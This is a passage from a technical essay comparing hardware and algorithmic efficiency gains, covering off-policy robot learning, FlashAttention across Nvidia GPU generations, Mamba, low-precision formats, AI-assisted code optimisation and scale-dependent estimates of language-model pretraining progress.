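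The number of times each step of experience is reused does not fully explain FlashSAC's lead over PPO. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, PPO went over each batch five times before discarding it, which is about as often as FlashSAC uses each step. But FlashSAC draws its steps from a history of up to 10 million, so each update includes behaviour from many earlier policies. Kim and colleagues found that such a history covered a much wider range of hand movements than the same amount of experience from a single policy. They think this is why FlashSAC's advantage is largest on robots with many joints.

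On the GPU tasks, Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million. The PPO run took about three times as much computing, so FlashSAC used only about a third more per step than PPO. In the invented example, method A's updates use 50 times as much computing per step as method B's.

Studies differ on whether more updates shorten training. Seo and colleagues found that additional updates made FastTD3 more sample-efficient but lengthened training. In their later work on walking humanoids, more updates per simulation step usually made training faster, and slow simulation on rough ground often became the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues found that FlashSAC learned faster with fewer updates. These findings can all be true because the methods use networks of different sizes and some tasks take longer to simulate than others. *FastDSAC* (2026), which presents another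 off-policy method for humanoids, warns that large batches and frequent updates can make the critic unstable. Some remedies need extra computation, which can use up the time saved.

### Putting the physics back on the CPU

Off-policy learning can also benefit from a second processor more easily than PPO can. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the physics on a 16-core AMD CPU and the learning on an RTX 4090. PPO training took about 109 minutes, only slightly less than the 111 to 121 minutes it took with the physics on the GPU. PPO alternates between gathering experience and learning from it, so one processor is often idle while the other works. The off-policy methods FastSAC and FlashSAC can learn from stored experience on the GPU while the CPU produces more.

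Jia and colleagues report speedups of 3.3 to 11 times over GPU-based systems on three humanoid tasks. Running simulation and learning at the same time can at most halve the total time if each takes as long as before, so speedups this large must have other causes too. One is that simulation and learning compete for the same chip when both run on the GPU. Jia and colleagues confirmed this by connecting their software to a GPU simulator, which made each round of training longer. Because they compared whole systems with different simulators and code, the figures do not show how much of the speedup came from using the CPU.

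CPU simulation has also become much faster. Jia and colleagues' version of MuJoCo simulated 518,000 steps per second for a Unitree G1 humanoid on a 64-core AMD Threadripper 9980X, and 35,000 on an older laptop processor. Both speeds are above the crossover speed in the invented example. Steps therefore need no longer be scarce in CPU simulation, provided the software uses all the cores well.

### Where each step still costs a lot

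At 50 actions a second on one physical robot, method A's 1 million steps would take about five and a half hours, B's 20 million more than four and a half days, and FlashSAC's 50 million more than eleven days. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that training on a real robot also causes wear and requires work to return the robot to its starting position. It describes on-policy learning as suitable when simulated data is easy to generate, and off-policy learning as often preferable on real robots. SERL, an off-policy system, automates rewards and resets so that the robot can keep training.

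Some simulated steps also still take a lot of computation. In Li and colleagues' task with hundreds of objects, the hand received 12 actions a second instead of the usual 60, so the simulator had to calculate more physics between actions. PQL's threefold advantage over PPO on this task fits the compute formula, although the task was also harder to learn.

Rendering camera images also adds computation. Li and colleagues trained a robot to balance a ball using images of only 48 by 48 pixels, and PQL learned faster than PPO and reached a higher score. In their tests with images, Kim and colleagues compared FlashSAC only with other off-policy methods, because simulation was slow. They limited training to 1 million steps, one-fiftieth as many as in the GPU tests. FlashSAC learned faster than the other methods and matched or beat their final scores.

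### One method on four GPUs

Li and colleagues ran PQL on four workstations with different GPUs and measured how long each took to simulate a million steps.

| GPU | 32-bit arithmetic, TFLOP/s | Ant, seconds | Shadow Hand, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 13.45 | 3.40 | 10.89 |
| RTX 3090 | 35.58 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| V100 | 16.4 | 2.12 | 9.05 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 2.00 | 8.65 |

The RTX 3090 has 2.6 times the peak arithmetic speed of the RTX 2080 Ti, from the previous generation, but it simulated Ant only twice as fast and the Shadow Hand 1.6 times as fast. From the V100 to the A100, arithmetic speed rose by 19% and simulation speed by about 5%. If network updates sped up in line with arithmetic, simulation took longer relative to updates on the newer chips, which would favour reusing simulated data. But Li and colleagues did not time the updates separately, and the workstations also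 had different CPUs.

PQL generally learned faster on the newer GPUs, but Li and colleagues did not include PPO in this comparison. Jia and colleagues list training times for several devices, but they ran PPO on one task and the off-policy methods on others. No published test appears to run PPO and an off-policy method on the same task across two GPU generations, so how a change of GPU affects the gap between them is unknown.

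## Attention code rewritten for each generation of Nvidia chips

*Attention* is the calculation a Transformer uses to relate each token of a text to the others. Programmers have rewritten attention code for three generations of Nvidia chips and measured its speed each time, so there is much better evidence across GPU generations for attention than for robot control.

For each token, the network computes three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. If one token's query closely matches another token's key, the second token's value gets a large weight in the first token's result. For a text of N tokens, the queries, keys and values form three matrices Q, K and V with N rows each, and the calculation is

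S = QKᵀ ÷ √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

*Softmax* turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the row's total. A model repeats this in many parallel *heads*, where d is usually 64 or 128.

S and P have N² entries each, far more than Q, K or V when the text is long. The standard implementation writes S to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes P, and reads that back for the last multiplication. This moves 4N² numbers, or 8N² bytes in a 16-bit format, while the two matrix multiplications take 4N²d operations. That is d/2 operations per byte, or 32 when d is 64, regardless of text length. By the roofline model, an A100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2020, needs about 156 operations per byte to reach its full arithmetic speed, so standard attention is heavily memory-bound.

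### The same result with less traffic

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to avoid writing S and P to main memory. In a technique called *tiling*, the program loads a block of Q, K and V into the chip's small, fast memory, does all three steps there, and moves on to the next block.

Softmax is difficult to compute in blocks because each weight depends on the total of a whole row. FlashAttention keeps a running total. For each row, it stores the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the unfinished output. It subtracts m from every score before taking the exponential, which keeps the exponentials from becoming too large. When a new block contains a larger score, it scales down the old sum and output to match the new maximum.

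A small example, using powers of 2 in place of powers of e, shows that the result is the same. Suppose the first block has scores 3 and 1 with values 10 and 20. Then m is 3, the weights are 1 and ¼, ℓ is 1.25 and the unfinished output is 15. The second block has one score, 5, with value 40. The new m is 5, so the program multiplies the old ℓ and output by 2^(3−5), or ¼, then adds the new weight, 1, to ℓ and 1 × 40 to the output. Now ℓ is 1.3125 and the output is 43.75, and dividing the output by ℓ gives 33.3. The direct calculation, with weights of 8, 2 and 32, also gives 33.3.

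Training needs S and P again in the *backward pass*, which computes how to adjust the network. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block from Q and K, which takes more arithmetic than reading stored copies but less time. Dao and colleagues measured both passes for a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the number of operations rose 13%.

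FlashAttention can save more memory traffic on a chip with more on-chip memory, because it can use larger blocks. Standard attention makes memory accesses in proportion to N² for long texts, and FlashAttention in proportion to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. In the A100 tests, however, blocks beyond 256 rows brought no further speedup because other parts of the chip then limited the speed.

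### Four versions on three chips

The speeds below are the highest reported for 16-bit formats. Version 1's speed comes from Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford group that developed it.

| Version | Chip | TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 124 | 40% |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| 2, unchanged | H100 | 335 | 34% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

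Once most of the memory traffic was gone, other limits slowed version 1 on the A100. The chip's units for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores, reach 312 TFLOP/s, while its general units reach only 19.5. An operation outside a matrix multiplication therefore takes 16 times as long. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) removed some of these operations, for example by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. It also divided each text among more of the A100's 108 processors, because version 1 left many of them idle when there were few texts and heads to work on. Finally, it reduced the data that groups of threads exchanged.

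This speeds up a whole model more when the text is longer. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens, training ran at 142 TFLOP/s per GPU without FlashAttention and 196 with version 2. With 8,000 tokens, version 2 tripled the speed, from 72 to 220.

Dao then ran the same code on an H100, the next generation. It ran roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as on the A100, although peak matrix speed had more than tripled. The range is wide because the H100 figure of 335 TFLOP/s covers both the forward and backward passes, while the A100 figure of 230 TFLOP/s covers only the forward pass. He expected a further speedup of 1.5 to 2 times from code that used the H100's new instructions.

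Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, achieved almost exactly that, with a speedup of 1.5 to 2.0 times in the forward pass. New instructions explain only part of the gain, since version 3 was also up to 1.5 times as fast as a version 2 rewritten to use them. The H100's matrix units can work while other units load data or calculate exponentials, but version 2 mostly did these things in turn. Exponentials had also come to take a large share of the time. The H100 does 989 trillion matrix operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so with d at 128 the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix multiplications. In version 3, two groups of threads alternate, one calculating its softmax while the other multiplies matrices, and separate threads fetch the data. In one test, removing either the separate fetching threads or the overlap between softmax and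 matrix multiplication within each group cut the speed by 12–14%.

The B200 made the imbalance worse. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) lists its matrix speed as 2.25 times that of the H100, while each processor's exponential unit and *shared memory*, on-chip memory that its threads share, are no faster per clock cycle. The B200 has a few more processors and a slightly faster clock, which raise the chip's total throughput for both by about 13%. For one 128 × 128 block in the forward pass, matrix multiplication and exponentials now take 1,024 cycles each. In the backward pass, shared memory access takes 3,328 cycles and matrix multiplication takes 2,560.

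Version 4 calculates 10–25% of the exponentials on the general units, using a polynomial. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times the exponential unit's, but rounding to BF16 hides nearly all of the difference. The program also skips the rescaling step unless the largest score has risen enough to require a factor of more than 256. For the backward pass, it keeps more intermediate results in a new on-chip memory beside the matrix units. It also pairs thread groups so that each group loads half of a matrix that both need, which cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles.

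Some of this may be useful for only one generation of chips. Nvidia doubled the speed of the exponential unit in the B300, so the polynomial should help much less there. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) replaces even version 1's running maximum with a fixed number where this is safe, which removes the rescaling. Together with other changes, this made its code 7.3% faster than version 4 on average on a B200, though slightly slower in one of the four kinds of test.

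### What carried over and what had to be rebuilt

Keeping S and P out of main memory has remained useful through all three generations and has probably become more valuable. Version 2 was up to 10 times as fast as standard attention on the A100, and version 3 was up to 16 times as fast on the H100, where memory is slower relative to arithmetic. On the B200, programmers are applying the same idea to the traffic between shared memory and the matrix units.

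Version 2 of the code still runs on a B200, but version 3 does not, because Blackwell chips lack the H100's matrix instructions. Even within the Blackwell generation, according to *MpFA* (2026), code for the RTX 5090 gaming card cannot make full use of the data-centre chips, because data reach the matrix units by a different route. Parts of the scheduling method do work on other chips. Version 4 assigns the longest pieces of work first, and this raised speed by 4–14% when Zadouri and colleagues tried it on an H200, a close relative of the H100.

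Versions 2, 3 and 4 each reach 71–75% of peak speed on the chip they were written for. Version 2 reached a smaller share of the peak when it moved to the H100, and version 3's twofold gain restored that share. Counting this gain as a separate multiplier on top of faster hardware therefore overstates progress. Peak matrix speed rose 7.2-fold from the A100 to the B200. Multiplying that by two for version 2 and by two again for version 3 gives about 29, but the best attention speed rose only 13-fold from version 1 to version 4.

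The rewriting also takes time. Nvidia described the H100 in 2022, but version 3 did not appear until July 2024. Until then, a laboratory that relied on version 2 got about a third of the chip's peak speed. The delay was probably shorter for Blackwell, which Nvidia described in 2024. The developers' blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, says that the code was first released eight months before the post, and that Nvidia has since added many of the techniques to its own library, which is now about as fast.

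### Fewer operations, but little time saved

Before FlashAttention, many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it. Some methods ignored most pairs of tokens, and others compressed the matrices. These methods often cut the number of operations from order N² to order N, but Dao and colleagues note that many were no faster in practice, because their designers had focused on reducing FLOP and neglected memory traffic. Exact FlashAttention was faster than all existing methods on texts of up to 512 tokens, but some approximations, such as Linformer, began to overtake it beyond about 1,000 tokens. Dao and colleagues also built an approximation into FlashAttention that skipped whole blocks of S. It ran two to four times as fast as the exact version, so doing fewer operations did save time when the code also limited memory traffic.

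*Depthwise convolution*, used in image-recognition networks, is a similar case. An ordinary convolution calculates each output from a small patch of the image across all channels (the separate layers of numbers that describe the image at each point). The depthwise version first filters each channel separately, then mixes the channels at each point. With 3 × 3 patches and 256 channels, the ordinary method takes 4,608 operations per output value and the depthwise version takes 530, or 8.7 times fewer. But the depthwise version passes the data through memory twice and does little arithmetic each time. The table applies the roofline model to both methods, assuming that every step reads and writes each 16-bit value once and that the filters add negligible memory traffic.

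| Chip | Ordinary, picoseconds per value | Depthwise and mixing | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 with a tenth of its matrix speed | 148 | 18.4 | 8.0× |
| A100 | 14.8 | 4.0 | 3.7× |
| H100 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.9× |
| Rubin | 1.15 | 0.36 | 3.2× |

These are calculated limits, and real code could do better by keeping data on the chip between the two steps. But they show how the same reduction in operations can bring nearly its full benefit on a slow processor, half as much on the H100 as on the A100, and more again on Rubin, where memory speed catches up.

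### Mamba and the hardware lottery

Mamba is an alternative to attention that reads a text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of it, called the *state*. Mamba's arithmetic grows in proportion to N instead of N². But updating the state token by token is not a matrix multiplication, so the first Mamba could not use the Tensor Cores for this step.

In Mamba-2 (2024), Tri Dao and Albert Gu simplified the update so that at each token, a single number a determines how much of a head's state survives. With b and c as lists of numbers computed from each token, the output y at token t is then a weighted sum of the inputs x at tokens s up to t:

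y_t = Σ (a_t × … × a_(s+1)) (c_t · b_s) x_s

Without the product of the a's, this is attention with no softmax, where c acts as the query, b as the key and x as the value. Mamba-2 therefore splits the text into chunks, processes each chunk with matrix multiplications, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. This takes somewhat more arithmetic than updating the state token by token, but the arithmetic runs on much faster units.

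*Mamba-3* (2026) addresses text generation, in which the model produces one token at a time. Each step fetches the state from memory but does little arithmetic on it, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. One variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as many operations per step as Mamba-2 with a state of the same size, yet it takes about the same time and makes better predictions. It also predicts as well as Mamba-2 with half the state and half the delay. This variant would look less efficient than Mamba-2 if measured by FLOP per token, and it might actually be less efficient on a chip with much slower arithmetic relative to its memory.

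In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. The figures for attention support her argument. An idea that cannot use matrix multiplication had a 16-fold disadvantage on the A100, and later chips have widened the gap for some operations. First-order methods for linear programming also fit her argument, since they existed for decades before there were GPUs to run them on.

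One reply to Hooker is that ideas don't win at random. Chip designers speed up matrix multiplication because the most useful models depend on it, and researchers can often recast a promising idea to suit the chip, as Dao and Gu did. This is a good answer for ideas that researchers have recast. But recasting Mamba meant restricting how its state could change, and it took people who knew both the mathematics and the hardware very well. Nobody can count the ideas that researchers dropped after one slow experiment. Chips designed for today's models also make it harder for a different kind of model to compete, which is part of Hooker's point.

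### Are 8-bit and 4-bit numbers hardware or algorithmic progress?

The speedup from shorter number formats, such as the doubling from FP8 on the H100, requires a chip built for them. The A100 has no FP8 matrix units, and Blackwell was the first generation to support FP4, which uses 4 bits per number.

Hardware support for FP8 is not enough on its own, because large models contain a few values far bigger than the rest, and eight bits cannot represent both well. Shah and colleagues multiplied Q and K by the same random rotation matrix, which spreads the large values over many entries and leaves QKᵀ unchanged. They also gave each block its own scale factor. In a test with artificial outliers, the two changes cut the error of FP8 attention by a factor of 2.6, but without the rotation there was no improvement. The remaining error was almost 50 times that of 16-bit attention. Speed rose from 740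 TFLOP/s in 16-bit to nearly 1,200 in FP8, less than double, partly because FP8 does not speed up the exponentials.

Shah and colleagues used FP8 only in the forward pass and left open how it affects large-scale training. Training is harder because the backward pass multiplies the same matrices along a different direction. Blackwell's low-precision instructions require the numbers that share a scale factor to lie along the direction of multiplication, so a program generally needs two low-precision copies of each matrix. *FLAMIA* (2026) instead uses one scale factor for 32 consecutive tokens across the full width of a head, which satisfies the FP8 instructions in both directions.

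Low precision does not reduce the number of operations, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP leaves out the speedup, or even shows a loss if rounding errors make the model worse. The speedup appears in the chip's FLOP per second. It seems most sensible to count it there, as hardware progress, and to treat the rotation and scale factors as the software that makes the faster format usable. They save no time on an A100. A forecaster who uses the FP8 speed for the chip and then adds a factor of two for low-precision algorithms counts the same gain twice.

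### AI systems that write the code

If AI systems can quickly rewrite code for a new chip, fewer gains will be lost between generations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which the company's Claude models must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

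This is strong evidence that AI systems can optimise code, but weaker evidence that they can adapt it to new chips. The speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, and FlashAttention-3 was at most twice as fast as code that experts had already optimised. Anthropic reports no test in which Claude adapts fast code from one chip to another. A program that Claude tuned by timing it on one machine might lose much of its advantage on the next, as FlashAttention-2 did.

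Still, Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and programmers choose block sizes and schedules for a new GPU in much the same way. *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that version 3's final settings came from such measurements, because deeper overlap and larger blocks compete for the same registers, the chip's fastest storage. Trials have also become quicker for both people and AI systems, because version 4, which is written in a Python-based language, compiles its forward pass in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for version 3.

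AI has helped with attention code for a new number format in at least one case. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) discloses that generative AI tools helped write the code, run the experiments and analyse the data, and states that its author checked the reported measurements. The disclosure does not say how much time this saved. A direct test would give an AI system version 2 and an H100, without access to version 3, and measure how long it took to get from 34% of the chip's peak to 75%.

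## Language-model pretraining methods at small and large compute

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers score its predictions with the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Better pretraining methods let a model reach the same loss with fewer FLOP, but researchers disagree about whether the reduction is the same in small training runs as in large ones.

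### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most of this debate goes back to one number. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. They fitted a formula in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the year Y:

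L = A ÷ (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

Y₀ is a reference year, and the other letters are constants. The formula treats each passing year as equivalent to adding parameters and data. If a 2020 model has the same loss as a larger 2015 model, the fit converts the difference in size into a rate of progress. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

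Halving the required compute every 8.4 months for ten years gives an efficiency gain of about 20,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called their estimate a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also warned that the estimate ignores scale dependence, since older networks such as the LSTM can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

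Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different problem with the formula, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Some have better ones, and laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If those with better algorithms use less data, data appears to help less than it does, and the fit attributes to the passage of time some improvements that came from data. If they use more data, the error is in the opposite direction.

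In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year looked like 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second, with a moderate correlation in each. Some evidence suggests that the first case is the real one. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a rough first correction would divide the rate by about nine. Applied to the whole estimate, that would reduce 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3.

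Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. Still, in a later newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". More data of the same kind may not resolve the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, could not test for scale dependence because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

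### Undoing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher chooses both the algorithm and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one feature at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer feature | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
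| Rescaling the network's internal values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 to 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions used inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, two ways of rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each training step | under 1.05 |

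Multiplying such factors overstates the total gain. For all the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. For four changes made since the first Transformers, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Testing a single old component in a newer model also measures how poorly that component fits with the rest of the model. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

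They then included other papers' estimates for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. This brings the total to about 76, almost 300 times less than 22,000.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on small Transformers of two sizes. The methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The methods they expected to need more compute made the smaller model worse than the baseline and the larger one about equal to it. This is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but neither model was large enough to show a benefit.

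### Why the Transformer's lead grows

No model can predict text perfectly, so some of the loss remains however much compute goes into training. The rest is the *reducible loss*, which usually falls as a power law in compute.

Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of C^−0.05 and a new one has C^−0.06, where C is compute. The two losses are equal at C = 1. The new method matches the old method's loss at compute C using only C^(5/6), because (C^(5/6))^−0.06 = C^−0.05. The efficiency gain is therefore C ÷ C^(5/6) = C^(1/6). If compute grows a millionfold, the gain grows tenfold without any change to either method.

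Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted curves of this kind, assuming that 1.9 of the loss is irreducible:

Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The size of the gain now depends on which of the two models has the stated compute. The table is calculated from these rounded fits. Its middle column shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer with the stated compute, and its last column shows how many times less a Transformer would need to match an LSTM with that compute.

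| Compute of the starting model, FLOP | LSTM matching a Transformer | Transformer matching an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 times more | 4 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 | 49 |
| 10²¹ | 1,300 | 180 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600 | 360 |

These two directions of the cross-era test differ by a factor of ten at the largest budget. The paper takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the frontier training budget of 2023 and estimates a total gain of 3,360 times, close to the figure in the middle column. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and methods that the paper treats as independent of scale for a factor of 2.6. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930.

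The paper attributes 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the two scale-dependent changes. Together they give a gain of about 1,309x, and log 1,309 is 88% of the log of the total gain, 3,360x. If their gains had stayed at 1x, the total would have been 2.6x.

Gundlach and colleagues say a 6.5-fold gap remains between their total and the 22,000, and suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents might explain it. But their total covers eleven years, while the 22,000 covers nine or ten. Eleven years of halving every 8.4 months would give about 54,000, so the gap is closer to 16-fold.

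### How far the curves can be trusted

According to the fits, an LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ho's newsletter post notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The total of 3,360 therefore relies on extending the LSTM curve by more than eight orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the exponents greatly affect the estimate over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so the existence of a large scale-dependent gain is more certain than its size.

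The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate at 11 sizes for each kind of network and tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one. But they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while Transformers have benefited from years of such work. Better settings could flatten or steepen the LSTM curve. On the other hand, the experiments could understate the Transformers' advantage, because they used sequences of 128 tokens and Transformers tend to do relatively better on longer ones.

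Other studies disagree about the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with compute than LSTMs. But they cite a translation study that found little difference in how designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, improved with more data.

A simple multiplier fails for LSTMs and Transformers within the range Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grew severalfold. Nobody has trained an LSTM near the size needed to check whether it also fails beyond that range, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in saying that they "show conclusively" that a simple multiplier is the wrong model.

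Published estimates also vary widely. Ho and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the Transformer's gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20 to 50 from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The estimates use different tasks and compare the Transformer with different networks, so they can't be joined into a curve.

### Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla correction

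The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size (N) against the amount of training data (D). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at more similar rates. Their result is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

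At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching by assuming that the Chinchilla formula is exactly right. Their equation gives these values:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule, FLOP | Gain from switching |
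|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Below that, Kaplan's models are slightly too small, and above it they become much too large. A laboratory working near that scale could not have noticed the mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the correction took two years partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

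The growing gain from correcting Kaplan's rule reflects how poorly the rule worked at scales its designers had not tested, so someone who had never used it would have gained nothing from the correction.

### The same models against different baselines

The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM explains why the mixture-of-experts series described earlier gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers. The lead does not grow if compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the paper's earlier version, gives a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 if compute grows as it did in reality, but a 155-fold gain if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the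 remaining gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The gain is even smaller at very small compute budgets. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of faster chips.

### Mixture of experts

An ordinary, or *dense*, Transformer uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with sets of smaller networks called experts, and a *router* picks one or a few experts for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Sanderson and colleagues cite Google's Switch Transformer. With 7 billion parameters, it clearly outperformed a dense model with 200 million parameters that did the same amount of arithmetic per token.

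Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts design halves the training compute at every scale. They took this figure from earlier studies instead of testing it, because routing is hard to get right in tiny models. One study of image recognition found a gain slightly below 2, and a language study found that its mixture-of-experts models approached dense models trained with twice the compute. A third study reported a gain of 3 but did not compare the models at their best settings.

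More recent work suggests that the gain is larger and grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula that uses a model's design to predict the gain. The formula predicted a gain of more than 7 for a new model with 17.5 billion parameters, and the trained model achieved it. This is better evidence than extending a curve from small models, because the prediction was tested. According to Forethought, the study's estimate of 7 applies at about 10²² FLOP, while another study estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain rises with compute, but they disagree about its size.

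Part of the disagreement with the constant factor of 2 may come from the number of experts. Gundlach and colleagues keep that number fixed in their estimate, and note that researchers have since found better ways to increase it as models grow. If the gain rises with compute, the series of mixture-of-experts models would show some progress even against dense Transformers.

All these figures measure arithmetic, and a mixture of experts saves arithmetic by using more memory and communication. At 16 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter Switch Transformer takes up 14 gigabytes, while the 200-million-parameter dense model takes up 0.4 gigabytes. Large models spread their experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back. *Towards Greater Leverage* leaves this overhead to future work, but says that it dominates practical efficiency when a model is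 trained on many machines.

A hypothetical example shows how much the cluster can matter. A dense model needs 100 hours of arithmetic and negligible time for communication. A mixture of experts reaches the same loss with a quarter of the arithmetic but spends another 10 hours moving data between chips, during which no arithmetic takes place.

| Cluster | Dense | Mixture of experts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
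| Original | 100 h | 35 h | 2.9× |
| Links a quarter as fast | 100 h | 65 h | 1.5× |
| Links four times as fast | 100 h | 27.5 h | 3.6× |
| Arithmetic four times as fast, links twice as fast | 25 h | 11.25 h | 2.2× |

The compute-equivalent gain is 4 in every row. A newer generation of chips, as in the last row, makes both models faster but reduces the advantage of the mixture of experts, because the chips' links have improved less than their arithmetic.

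Routing also lowers operational intensity. If each token uses 2 of 64 experts, each expert processes one token in 32 on average. An H100 needs about 300 tokens per matrix to reach its full arithmetic speed in BF16, so keeping the experts compute-bound would take a batch of over 9,000 tokens. Rubin has faster memory and would need only about 6,000. Large training runs can usually supply batches this large, but small runs may not.

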